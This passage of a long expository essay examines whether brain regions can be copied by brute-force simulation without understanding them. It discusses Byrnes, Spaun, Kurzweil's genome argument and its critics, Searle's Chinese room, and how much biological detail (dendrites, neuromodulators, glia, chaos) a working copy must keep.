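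Byrnes's most general point is that builders who don't understand a brain region can't diagnose a faulty copy of it. His example is a dispute about where brains store what they learn. A minority of researchers think neurons store much of it in the cell nucleus, through changes in which genes are active. Byrnes sides with the majority, who think learning mainly changes synapses, but he doubts that a copy could ignore the nucleus. If a copy leaves out gene activity and then misbehaves, the builders can't tell whether that omission is to blame. They have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it". If they knew what gene activity contributed to that part of the brain, they could work out what they were losing and perhaps find a substitute.

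This overstates the difficulty somewhat. Builders who have recordings from the living region can look for the first place where the copy's activity differs from them, even without a theory of what the region does. That gives them only a weak clue to the fault, because brains are noisy and a copy will differ from the recordings almost everywhere.

Byrnes also questions whether copying leaves less to study. He suspects that the brain has about as many types of component as functional circuits, whereas advocates of copying assume that a few types of component form a huge variety of circuits. The thalamus, for instance, contains junctions that join three neurons instead of two, with a dendrite acting as an output. Many receptors set off chains of chemical reactions that can alter almost anything about a cell, over almost any length of time. In a more careful form of Kurzweil's genome argument,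 Byrnes reasons that the number of functional circuits is probably in the low thousands at most, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain and the rest of the body.

In a reply to the post, a participant in a workshop group called "Lo-Fi Uploading" agreed that bottom-up neuroscience was too complex and expensive, but saw no need to understand the brain either. The commenter proposed filming and recording a mouse in a laboratory full of sensors, then training an artificial neural network to control a simulated mouse body in the same way. Such a copy would be a simulation in the narrow sense, with the usual weakness in unfamiliar situations.

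Another commenter asked how anyone could verify a high-level copy. It might omit some subtle behaviour its designers never noticed, whereas a simulation of every molecule would leave little room for doubt. This is a good objection, and it uses Byrnes's own argument against him. A functional model does what its builders think the region does, so it can pass all their tests and still be wrong.

A third commenter thought copies of human brains must be very far off, because researchers had failed to reproduce the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Byrnes urged caution about this inference. The researcher davidad had worked on copying the worm and was still hopeful about human brains. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the post that prompted Byrnes to write, discusses a plan that would meet part of his objection by measurement. Researchers would label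 the receptor proteins in expanded brain tissue with fluorescent barcodes to see which receptors each cell has. The post says that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that researchers can't label enough proteins this way.

### Spaun, a model built from its functions

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo tried the opposite approach to brute force. In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith and colleagues, 2012), they presented Spaun, a network of 2.5 million simple spiking neurons. Its input is a series of small images of digits and symbols, and its output is the movement of a simulated arm that writes. The same network performs eight tasks, in any order and without adjustment in between:

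| Task | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Copy drawing | Reproduce a handwritten 2 in the same style |
| Image recognition | Identify a handwritten 2 and write it in a standard style |
| Gambling | Learn which of three options pays best as the odds change |
| List memory | Write out 0 1 5 8 7 3 after seeing it |
| Counting | Start from 3 and count on 5 |
| Question answering | Give the second number in a list |
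| Rapid variable creation | Given 0014 → 14 and 0094 → 94, complete 0074 |
| Fluid reasoning | Given 1, 11, 111 and 4, 44, 444, complete 5, 55 |

The method is easiest to follow from three equations that Bekolay, Stewart and colleagues, in *Spaun*, a poster about the model, set out. Each group of neurons stands for a list of numbers x:

aᵢ(x) = Gᵢ[αᵢ eᵢ·x + Jᵢ]
x̂ = Σ aᵢ(x) dᵢ
ωᵢⱼ = αⱼ dᵢ·eⱼ

In the first equation, neuron i's activity aᵢ depends on how closely x lines up with the neuron's preferred direction eᵢ. The gain αᵢ and the background current Jᵢ differ from neuron to neuron, and Gᵢ converts the total current into firing. The second equation estimates x by summing the activities, each multiplied by a decoding weight dᵢ. The third gives the strength of the synapse from neuron i to neuron j in the next group. To send the next group a function of x instead of x itself, the designer has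 a computer find decoding weights that approximate that function. Eliasmith's group chose the functions and calculated most of the synapses from them, whereas the Allen Institute's team estimated its model's synapses from data.

To remember a list, Spaun converts each image into a pattern that stands for a concept, such as TWO. It combines this with a pattern for the item's position, using a mathematical operation called convolution, and adds the result to a single running total in memory. To recall the list, Spaun reverses the operation for one position at a time. Eliasmith and colleagues found that Spaun, like people, remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Of 22 average human scores on a similar task, 17 fell within the range obtained from 40 versions of the model.

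Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits that were not in its training data, compared with about 98% for people. On the reasoning task it scored 88% and people scored 89%, though the human figure covers only 5 of the 36 puzzles in the original intelligence test. Eliasmith explains in *Building a Behaving Brain* that the group based the model's rate of memory decay on human experiments outside the eight tasks, to avoid fitting the model to its results.

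Eliasmith and colleagues list several of Spaun's limits. It can't learn a completely new task, and its connections change only during the gambling task. It can't move its eye. Its concepts hardly extend beyond the digits from 0 to 9, and it covers about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas that anatomists usually distinguish, with too few neurons in each. Simulating one second of behaviour took about 2.5 hours on a supercomputer, which is 9,000 times slower than real time. To get the reduction in computing that Kurzweil expected, a modeller would have to replace the neurons with more efficient code. Eliasmith kept the neurons so that the model's spikes could be compared with those of animals.

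It is also uncertain how much Spaun reveals about real brains. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), Eliasmith took his success with simple neurons as evidence that brains don't depend on more complicated ones for these tasks. This is fairly weak evidence, because engineers can build systems that recognise digits and remember lists from many kinds of component. The matches to human errors and animal recordings are stronger evidence.

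In *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models* (2014), Eliasmith objected that the large models from the Human Brain Project and IBM did not "exhibit interesting psychological" behaviours, so researchers could not compare them with much of what they know about the brain. The same year, his group proposed that modellers make large models useful by tying them closely to behaviour and using methods that allow the level of detail to vary. The group was wary of anyone who insisted on one correct level of detail and expected interesting behaviour to emerge from it.

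*BioSpaun* later put the second guideline into practice by giving parts of Spaun's visual and frontal cortex much more detailed neurons and simulating the effect of tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. Performance fell as the dose rose. The original model could not have been used for this experiment because its neurons have no channels to block. In *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (2015), the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski compares Spaun with Markram's Blue Brain project and similarly argues that an explanatory model should contain only the details that make a causal difference to what it explains.

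Scientists in the Human Brain Project replied that critics had mistaken its purpose. In *Scientific case brain simulations*, Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) say the aim was less to model particular regions than to build general-purpose simulators on which other researchers could run many candidate models. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it means dropping the claim that a simulation can replace understanding, since researchers still have to devise the models.

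### How long understanding might take

Advocates of copying can answer that measuring a brain may be quicker than understanding one, and some of Byrnes's own evidence supports them. Leng's group needed two decades to explain a single reflex, even though they knew what it was for. Schons thinks mapping all of a mouse brain's wiring could take five years. Byrnes also quotes a history of neuroscience, which he had not checked, on a dispute over how eyes detect movement. Researchers have disagreed for over half a century about two models, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. A wiring map of a fly's motion-detecting circuit, published in 2017, did not settle the dispute, even though it marked which synapses excite and which inhibit.

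The principles people propose can also be wrong. Marr published a theory of how the retina separates the colour of a surface from the colour of the light falling on it, but later wrote in *Vision* that he no longer thought it was at all correct. Experiments on human perception also convinced him and Poggio that the brain does not use their first method for matching the two eyes' images. They kept the computational theory and devised a second method. A model of the visual cortex built around the first method would have computed depth, but not in the way the brain does.

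Sometimes copying comes first and helps people find the principle. Kurzweil recalls Poggio saying that Poggio's group had borrowed a coding scheme from the early visual cortex for its computer vision programs. Performance jumped, and the group only later worked out why. Byrnes's preferred plan leaves room for this. Its first step is to map a human brain's connections and collect as much other data as possible, which is also the first step for people who want to copy the brain without understanding it. He would then try to work out how the brain functions, and go back to measure whatever the first scan had missed.

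## Why critics doubt that computing power alone yields intelligence

People who argue over whether to copy the brain or explain it usually assume that computers will be fast enough. Other critics think computing power gets too much attention. Many forecasts of machine intelligence start with an estimate of how fast the brain computes, then ask when a machine of that speed will be affordable. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, for instance, Kurzweil expected that by 2020, $1,000 would buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain. Critics doubt such forecasts for several reasons, some of which don't apply to a detailed copy of a brain region.

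### Speed and software

In *Human Compatible*, a book about controlling advanced AI, Russell (2019) argues that software, not hardware, is holding AI back. He jokes that running a flawed algorithm on a faster machine just gives the wrong answer sooner.

Kurzweil agrees that software is necessary. *Kurzweil, Ray*, a page on the management writer Tom Peters's website, quotes him as saying that without it "we'll just have very fast calculators". On Edge, he said he expected the software by around 2030, about ten years after the hardware.

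In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) doubted that software would keep pace with hardware. He accepted Moore's law, the trend by which computing at a given price doubles in speed about every year and a half, making machines a million times faster over 30 years. But he complained that programmers hardly get better at writing software. In 1990, his laptop took about an hour to index its files for searching. By 2000, he had a far faster laptop, but the same job ran overnight.

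Lanier blamed this partly on mismatched hardware, since disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. He also blamed mathematics, because doubling the size of a problem often much more than doubles the work. Suppose a machine becomes 1,000 times faster. If the work grows in proportion to the problem's size, the machine can handle a problem 1,000 times larger in the same time. If the work grows with the square of the size, it can handle one only about 32 times larger. If each item added to the problem doubles the work, it can handle about ten more items.

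Kurzweil answered that the brain works in real time even though its connections are at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. He concluded that efficient parallel methods must exist, and he expected researchers to observe and replicate them.

Lanier's point about scaling is a weak objection to brute-force simulation. The simulator runs a short loop, and its work grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons and synapses, so a region twice as large takes about twice the arithmetic if each neuron keeps the same number of synapses. Lanier also called large programs "brittle", meaning that they break instead of bending, but most of a brain model is data, and the program that runs it can be fairly small. His concern about mismatched hardware is more serious, because the chips in a large simulation have to pass spikes to one another.

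Russell's joke that a faster computer just gives the wrong answer sooner applies fully to brain simulation. If the update rules are wrong, the simulated brain activity will be wrong however fast the machine runs. Faster machines do let modellers test more versions of the rules, but they can't test them all. Trying every combination of ten values for each of 100 parameters would take 10¹⁰⁰ runs, and a detailed neuron model can have far more than 100 parameters. More efficient search methods exist, but they need recordings from real brains to compare the simulations against.

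Even so, speed has been more useful in AI than the joke suggests. Humphrys points out in *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI* that faster machines have suddenly made older algorithms more useful throughout the field's history, and that graphics chips helped some of them enormously. Some algorithms that seemed bad may therefore only have needed faster hardware.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" by 2045, when machines would outrun all human capabilities. They argued that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that a "complexity brake" slows the growth of that understanding. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it,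 and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

Allen and Greaves also thought that science advances too irregularly to track the steady improvement of hardware. Their examples included the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, and the discovery that the cortex is organised in columns. Nobody could have predicted when either discovery would happen by extrapolating chip speeds.

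Allen and Greaves argued that even with good brain scans, modellers would need to understand how the parts behave. They held that researchers had little of that understanding and that it wasn't growing exponentially. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that scanning allows people to model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already considered this possibility. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, which sets out their argument in numbered steps, includes a separate step on "duplicating" brains.

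They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because "we also need to know how everything functions together" (quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*). Like Marr's remark about feathers, this goes too far, since a simulation given the right rule for each muscle and feather would reproduce how they function together. But the diagram doesn't contain those rules either, so Cannon's scanner would provide only part of what a simulation needs.

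How much the brake slows copying depends on scale separation. If a fairly simple rule captures what a synapse does to signals, further discoveries about the molecules inside it won't delay the copy. If the molecules affect behaviour in ways the rule misses, as they seem to in Byrnes's example of taste aversion, many of these discoveries will add details the model must include.

The complexity brake lacks the numbers needed to support a claim about dates. AI Impacts objects that slow progress and a long way to go don't by themselves show that researchers will miss a particular deadline. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) had similarly complained that Kurzweil offered no measure of how much people knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning it. Both complaints are fair. Allen and Greaves also doubted that AI researchers could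 build an equivalent of the brain from scratch by 2045, but the success of large trained networks since then is strong evidence against that view.

### Kurzweil's genome argument

Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen and Greaves a week later in *Kurzweil responds*. He first complained that Allen did not appear to have read the book whose title he was paraphrasing. He repeated his argument, based on the genome's small size, to counter the complexity brake.

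He had given the calculation a year earlier, and Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, reproduced it in order to attack it:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of this is repetition. One sequence, called ALU, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Compression reduces the total to about 50 million bytes.
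3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, this comes to a million lines of code.

Myers called the premise "utterly false". He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools with conditional instructions for when cells should use them. A brain forms only as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, so he regarded the genome as the data and development as the program. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control how cells multiply. By Kurzweil's accounting it would take up about 12 bytes. But its role depends on several other proteins, so nobody could have worked it out from those bytes, and biologists had to discover it by experiment.

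In his second post, Myers compared the genome to an Intel processor. The number of transistors in the chip doesn't limit the complexity of the operating systems and games people have written for it. Likewise, if a small seed starts a process and later events keep adding information, the size of the seed is a poor guide to the complexity of the result.

The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. As *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* points out, both accepted that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from its genome alone. Kurzweil said he was arguing only about the amount of information in the design. An inequality makes the remaining dispute clearer. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x, which computer scientists call the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Then, give or take a small constant,

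K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(development) + K(environment)

Here "development" means the starting cell and the rules by which it grows. Kurzweil's calculation counts only the genome, and Myers objects that the cell and the rules may add a lot to the total.

Kurzweil has a decent answer for a newborn's brain. Development obeys ordinary physics and chemistry, whose basic laws take little space to write down, and the egg and the womb probably don't add an enormous amount of information. But a program that relied on those laws alone would have to simulate an embryo's growth almost molecule by molecule, which no foreseeable computer could do. A faster program would need shortcuts, such as a table of what each protein does in each type of cell. The table would make the program longer, and filling it in would require experiments like those that revealed the role of RHEB.

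Kurzweil may be right that a short program for a brain exists, but finding and running it could both take far too long.

The argument is even less useful for copying an adult's brain region. The environment term then includes years of experience, and the copy requires the finished wiring, which takes far more information to describe than the instructions for growing it. Kurzweil himself estimated on Edge that data on the brain's connections alone would amount to a million times the information in the genome.

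### Why a network of the right size is not a brain

Even that estimate may be low. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of where each of 100 trillion connections ends would take up some 450 trillion bytes. That is about 20 million times the 23 million bytes that Kurzweil allowed for the genome on Edge. (Most connections are local, so a more efficient list would be shorter.)

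A generic network leaves out nearly all of this. Its builders know roughly how often one type of cell connects to another at a given distance, and they assign the individual connections at random to match, as modellers have done in human-scale simulations. The network may have the right number of neurons, firing at realistic rates, and still contain no skills or memories. Similarly, a chip with the 6502's transistors connected at random would not run Donkey Kong, even if the average number of connections were right.

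Myers argued that a brain built from identical pyramidal neurons, a type common in the cortex, wouldn't work even as a generic human brain, let alone as a copy of Kurzweil's. Pyramidal neurons are easy to recognise as a type, but each is "as unique as a snowflake", and the genome doesn't specify the differences. Myers gave no evidence about how precise the differences must be. Any two people's brains are wired differently and both can see, so many arrangements must work, though they are surely a tiny share of all possible ones.

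Myers also observed that a perfect emulator of an Intel chip doesn't come with the video game Halo: Reach. Nobody sells the brain's software on a disc, so he concluded that researchers would have to work out how it functions and reverse-engineer it. This doesn't follow, because people can copy a game without understanding its code if they can read the disc. His example shows that copying a brain requires its learned state, which the scanner would have to capture.

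Kurzweil would reply that a child starts with roughly a generic network. He described the young cerebellum as "essentially randomly wired" until the child learns to walk, talk and catch a ball.

Young brains are not entirely generic, since a foal can stand within hours of birth, before it has had much time to learn. A simulated infant would also need accurate rules for plasticity and a body, real or simulated, to learn with. Schons reports that a simplified model of a whole human brain ran 120 times slower than real time. At that speed, the first five years of childhood would take 600 years. A faster machine could shorten this greatly, but that would help only if the learning rules were right.

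### Searle's brain simulator

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined being locked in a room with a rule book, written in English, for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

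One response, which Searle named the brain simulator reply, is to suppose that the program is a brute-force simulation that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker answering the questions. Anyone who denies that a machine running this program understands Chinese would seem to have to deny that the speaker does.

Searle thought this an odd reply for supporters of AI to make, because their whole idea had been that one could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then changed the thought experiment so that the man in the room operates a system of water pipes, in which every connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the right answer comes out. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The system has the same formal pattern of firing as the brain,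 but in his view it lacks the brain's causal power to produce mental states, just as a computer simulation of a fire cannot burn anything down.

The usual answer to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man working the pipes does not. Searle replied that the man could in principle memorise the pipes and work them in his imagination, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. It is hard to know how far to trust intuitions about such a man. He would need about three million years to reproduce one second of the Chinese speaker's thought, assuming 100 trillion synapses that each carry one spike a second, and one second to work each valve.

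Searle's argument leaves open whether a simulation could perform intelligently. In his own example, the pipes produce the right answers, and he denies only that this amounts to understanding. A simulated fire burns nothing, but a simulated calculator gives correct sums, and the simulated 6502 chip ran real Atari games. A brain region is more like the calculator, since its job is to turn incoming signals into outgoing ones.

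The argument matters greatly to anyone who hopes to survive as a copy or wants to know whether a copy could suffer. Experiments may never settle it. Kurzweil, writing on Edge, thought that no device could detect subjective experience unless its makers had built philosophical assumptions into it, and that people know about one another's experience only from behaviour. If he was right, a copy that behaved exactly like the original would not refute Searle.

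### What unlimited computing power would leave undone

Russell and Lanier give good reasons to doubt forecasts of machine intelligence based on hardware alone. Even if neuroscientists had an unlimited computer, they would still need a program to run on it, and Myers explains why simulating 86 billion generic neurons wouldn't provide one.

Advocates of detailed copying can accept these points, because they plan to take the program from a brain. If Myers is right that the differences between neurons matter, his point supports copying them in detail. Searle's argument, if it is sound, bears on whether a copy would understand anything, not on what it could do.

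Allen and Greaves's point about the brain's parts is the objection that still troubles researchers who want to copy brain regions. Unlimited computing power would not give them data on how a synapse changes over an afternoon. The objection is less serious if a copy can leave out much of this detail.

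## How much biological detail a working copy must keep

Advocates of copying and their opponents disagree first about how much detail a copy needs, because this determines both what researchers must measure and how much computing the model requires. Sandberg and Bostrom report an informal poll of experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Most thought a copy of a whole brain would need a level of detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks ion channels and the concentrations of chemicals in each cell. Two hoped a coarser model would be enough, and two suspected that the first copies would have to track how proteins combine. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the question of which details are necessary as central and unresolved.

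### What makes a level self-contained

A level of detail is not self-contained if two situations that look identical at that level can turn out differently. For example, modellers often describe a synapse with one number, its strength. But many synapses become temporarily weaker or stronger after repeated use, so two synapses of equal strength can affect the next cell differently if one has just been busier. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, one to three extra variables per synapse can usually represent this, without simulating the chemistry behind the change. So adding a variable that summarises the missing process may repair a level that is too coarse. The modeller has to know that something is missing, which was the difficulty with Byrnes's taste-aversion neurons.

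No coarse rule is exact, so the modeller must also decide how much error to accept, and in which behaviour. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) examined a simulated circuit that produces a fly's walking rhythm. Earlier researchers had cut it down to 148 neurons. When Mahdavi's team allowed the rhythm score, which runs from 0 to 1, to fall by at most 0.05, they could not remove even one more neuron. When they allowed a fall of 0.10, different circuits of about the same size also passed. Which neurons mattered also depended on the task. The best circuits they found for two tasks used 11 optional neurons between them and shared only 3. The 148-neuron circuit also reportedly cannot adjust the rhythm's frequency to the stimulus, as the full model can, and a test of the rhythm alone would miss this.

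Some modellers go much further and replace thousands of neurons with their average activity. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, set out the conditions for doing this, including that the neurons in each group are similar and that the averages at each step depend only on those at the step before. They argue that reproducing every spike is often the wrong test. A model can miss individual spikes and still get a population's firing rate and variability right. Averaging suits research on sleep or anaesthesia, where whole populations change together, but is much less suitable for copying somebody's memories, which probably depend on differences between neighbouring cells that an average removes.

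### Imitating a single cortical neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much a point neuron leaves out. They trained artificial neural networks to imitate models of neurons and looked for the network size each model required. Their main target was a compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from rat cortex, with 12 ion channels in each dendritic segment. They sent random spikes into synapses all over its dendrites and recorded the resulting voltage and spikes. A network then had to predict this output at each millisecond from the preceding input.

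| Neuron model | Network that imitated it well | Spike-prediction score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Full pyramidal cell | 7 layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 |

The score is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The seven-layer network also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. The published version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that five to eight layers are needed and that the network also worked on inputs very unlike its training data.

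These scores slightly overstate the network's accuracy, because the neuron is silent in nearly every millisecond. In the integrate-and-fire test, the neuron fired about twice a second. Beniaguev's team accepted false alarms in 0.2% of milliseconds, which is also about two a second. Many of these false alarms were probably real spikes that the network placed a few milliseconds early or late.

NMDA receptors account for most of the pyramidal cell's complexity. The current through one of these receptors lasts for tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage, which neighbouring synapses affect. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When Beniaguev's team removed the NMDA currents, leaving only the faster AMPA receptors, a neural network with a single hidden layer was enough to reproduce the cell's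 behaviour. To model one dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses, they needed just four units, one of which responded to the order in which the synapses fired.

If an integrate-and-fire neuron is equivalent to one unit, a modeller who substitutes it for a pyramidal cell discards most of what the cell can do. This is a serious problem for anyone who calls a network of point neurons an emulation of the cortex. It doesn't prove that such a network would fail at the cortex's job, because the test inputs were random and a cell in a working brain may use only part of its range. Beniaguev and colleagues also stress that their network size is an upper limit, since training may have missed a smaller network that works as well. The required size also depends on what the network has to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes how Poirazi and Mel represented a pyramidal cell with a two-layer network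 in 2003, when researchers were predicting average firing rates instead of individual spikes.

The seven-layer network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model it imitated. It is a working example of what a brute-force modeller wants, a coarse rule that nobody derived from a theory of the cell. In such a copy, learning would change the input weights, which correspond to synapses, and leave the deeper layers fixed.

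However, Beniaguev's team trained their network to imitate a model of a rat cell that left out plasticity and neuromodulation, so the network could not learn their effects. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* also finds that human cells are harder to imitate than rat cells at every network depth tested, probably because human cells have larger dendrites and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

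### One rhythm from many settings

Once modellers have chosen a level, they have to set its parameters. Neuroscientists have learned a lot about how exact these need to be from a small circuit in the nervous system of crabs and lobsters. Three kinds of neuron in the circuit fire bursts in a fixed order, producing the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the animal's stomach. A common model reduces the circuit to three cells and seven inhibitory synapses.

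In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated millions of versions of this circuit, each with different strengths for its ion channels and synapses. Many versions with very different settings produced nearly the same rhythm. Later work has repeatedly found the same thing. For example, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of simplified model circuits with closely matching rhythms in which 7 of the 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94% of their permitted values.

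Copying is easier because many combinations of values produce the rhythm, and the copier only has to find one of them. If the rhythm required one exact combination, ordinary measurement error would ruin any copy.

Averaging measurements from different animals can produce parameter values that don't work together. Suppose a circuit keeps its rhythm only when the product of two conductances is about 16. An animal with values of 2 and 8 is healthy, and so is one with 8 and 2. A modeller who averages the two animals gets 5 and 5, with a product of 25, and the model fails even though every measurement was correct. Builders of large cortical models usually have to combine data from many animals, so they could easily assemble a circuit that no living animal has.

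Tolerance also depends on which parameter is wrong. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which maps the working settings of a pyloric model with 31 parameters, notes that neural systems can be robust to some changes and highly sensitive to others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the pyloric rhythm tolerates changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own ion channels. This is a problem for models that rely on a connectome, because electron microscopes show synapses clearly but reveal very little about ion channels.

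A copy with the right rhythm may still be wrong in ways that don't show under normal conditions. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how disturbances, such as injecting current into a cell, can expose differences between circuits that had seemed identical. So a modeller should compare the copy with the original under disturbance as well as under normal conditions. If the copy will only run under normal conditions, the hidden differences may not matter.

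### How far wiring constrains activity

A connectome supplies far more of a network's parameters than it leaves out. For 1,000 neurons with 100 inputs each, it covers 100,000 connections. If each neuron has an unknown threshold and an unknown gain (how steeply its activity rises with its input), only 2,000 parameters are missing.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much those missing numbers matter. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", to represent a brain, and gave a second, the "student", the same wiring but different neuron properties. They adjusted the student's properties until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Some teachers used real wiring from either the circuit that controls a fly larva's movements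 or the one that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that wiring alone was often not enough to determine a network's activity, since networks with the same connectome could perform the same task with different activity. Recording from a small subset of neurons largely solved this problem. A model network with the same connectome then predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but these predictions failed without the connectome.

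The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the size of the network. A modeller needs about as many recordings for a million neurons as for a thousand if the activity of each network is a mixture of ten patterns. The theory also identifies the most informative neurons to record.

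This is encouraging for brute force, because connectomes are growing much faster than the share of a brain that anyone can record. But the student and teacher followed the same kind of equations, so the result assumes that the modeller has already found the right level of detail. A region of human cortex may also have many more dimensions of activity than a circuit that moves a larva. However, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found that inferring function from wiring is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as neurons in real brains do.

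A useful connectome must also include the strength of each connection, and for a long time nobody knew whether this could be estimated from images. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler, Köstinger and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal cells in slices of cortex to measure how strongly one affected the other, then examined the synapses between the same cells under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were stronger, so a modeller can estimate strength from an image.

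The estimate leaves out variation in transmitter release. According to the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, each synapse has several sites that can release transmitter at once, where neuroscientists had assumed a single release. A synapse's effect can therefore vary more than they had thought, and its size may indicate only the average effect. Release may also differ between synapses. As *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* recounts, Markram's group had found in earlier recordings from rats that one cell's response to another varied 20-fold between pairs. The group attributed most of this variation to differences in how likely synapses were to release transmitter, but couldn't rule out differences in synapse size because their staining hid the synapses' details.

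### Plasticity, chemical signals and other cells

How much plasticity a copy needs depends on how long it has to run. The temporary changes in synapses after repeated use affect hearing and the control of movement, so even a copy that runs for a few seconds should include them. Lasting changes in synaptic strength matter for anything the copy should remember. Some of the tiny spines that carry synapses appear or disappear over hours or days, though most last for months. Dendrites grow and retract over months. Sandberg and Bostrom think this remodelling is probably important for learning. They would leave out the birth of new neurons if the copy only had to work for a few days.

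A copy that omits neuromodulation can get stuck in one activity pattern. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes model circuits that switched between rhythms when the properties of their neurons changed, while the wiring stayed fixed. It also explains that this switching is hard to copy from averages, because neurons with different internal settings can behave alike in isolation but respond very differently to the same change. A modeller who matched each cell's resting behaviour might therefore get the wrong result when a modulator was added.

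Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and thought that modelling all their interactions was "probably crucial". Many act on cells that have no synapse with the neuron releasing them. In simulations, dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away. Researchers who mapped signalling in the roundworm found influences between neurons that its wiring diagram did not predict. Sensors that work in living brains can detect only a small fraction of these chemicals, so most of the necessary measurements don't exist yet.

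Gap junctions are channels that let current pass directly between two cells. In the pyloric circuit, they join the neuron that sets the pace to two others, and the three cells together form the pacemaker. A map of only chemical synapses would miss this link. The standard model also leaves out gap junctions, but its builders knew what the junctions did and merged the joined cells into one. Someone copying the circuit without that knowledge would have to include the junctions.

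The evidence about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is weaker. Some glia wrap axons in insulation that makes spikes travel faster, which a model can represent as shorter delays. Others release transmitters that excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and pass slow waves of calcium to one another. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a copy would need at least ten times as much storage if these waves carry information in fine detail. The waves take seconds, so the program could update them less often, and it would need less than ten times as much computing.

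Zanichelli and colleagues propose to settle such questions in small animals. Researchers would measure the wiring, molecules and activity of one individual worm, fish or fly, build the most complete model they could, and find out which details it needs. The plan is sensible, although results from a worm may not apply to a mouse.

### Chaos and the brain's own noise

All of these approximations introduce errors, and in a chaotic system errors grow. Suppose that a copy's error at one step is e, that each step multiplies the existing error by L, and that the model adds a new error ε every time:

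eₜ₊₁ = L eₜ + ε

Suppose each time step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error ε. If L is below 1, the error levels off at ε/(1 − L). If L is above 1, it grows exponentially. With L at 1.1 and steps of one millisecond, an initial error of one part in a million grows a millionfold in about 145 milliseconds, even if the model adds no new errors, so no improvement in measurement could keep such a copy matching the original for long.

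Sandberg and Bostrom reply with their weaker standard for emulation, which only requires errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. A living brain produces meaningful thoughts even though random events in its cells constantly disturb it. Sandberg and Bostrom also point to people whose brain activity stopped temporarily when they nearly drowned in cold water. Some recovered with their personalities intact, so the brain's structure can restore normal activity even after its exact pattern is lost.

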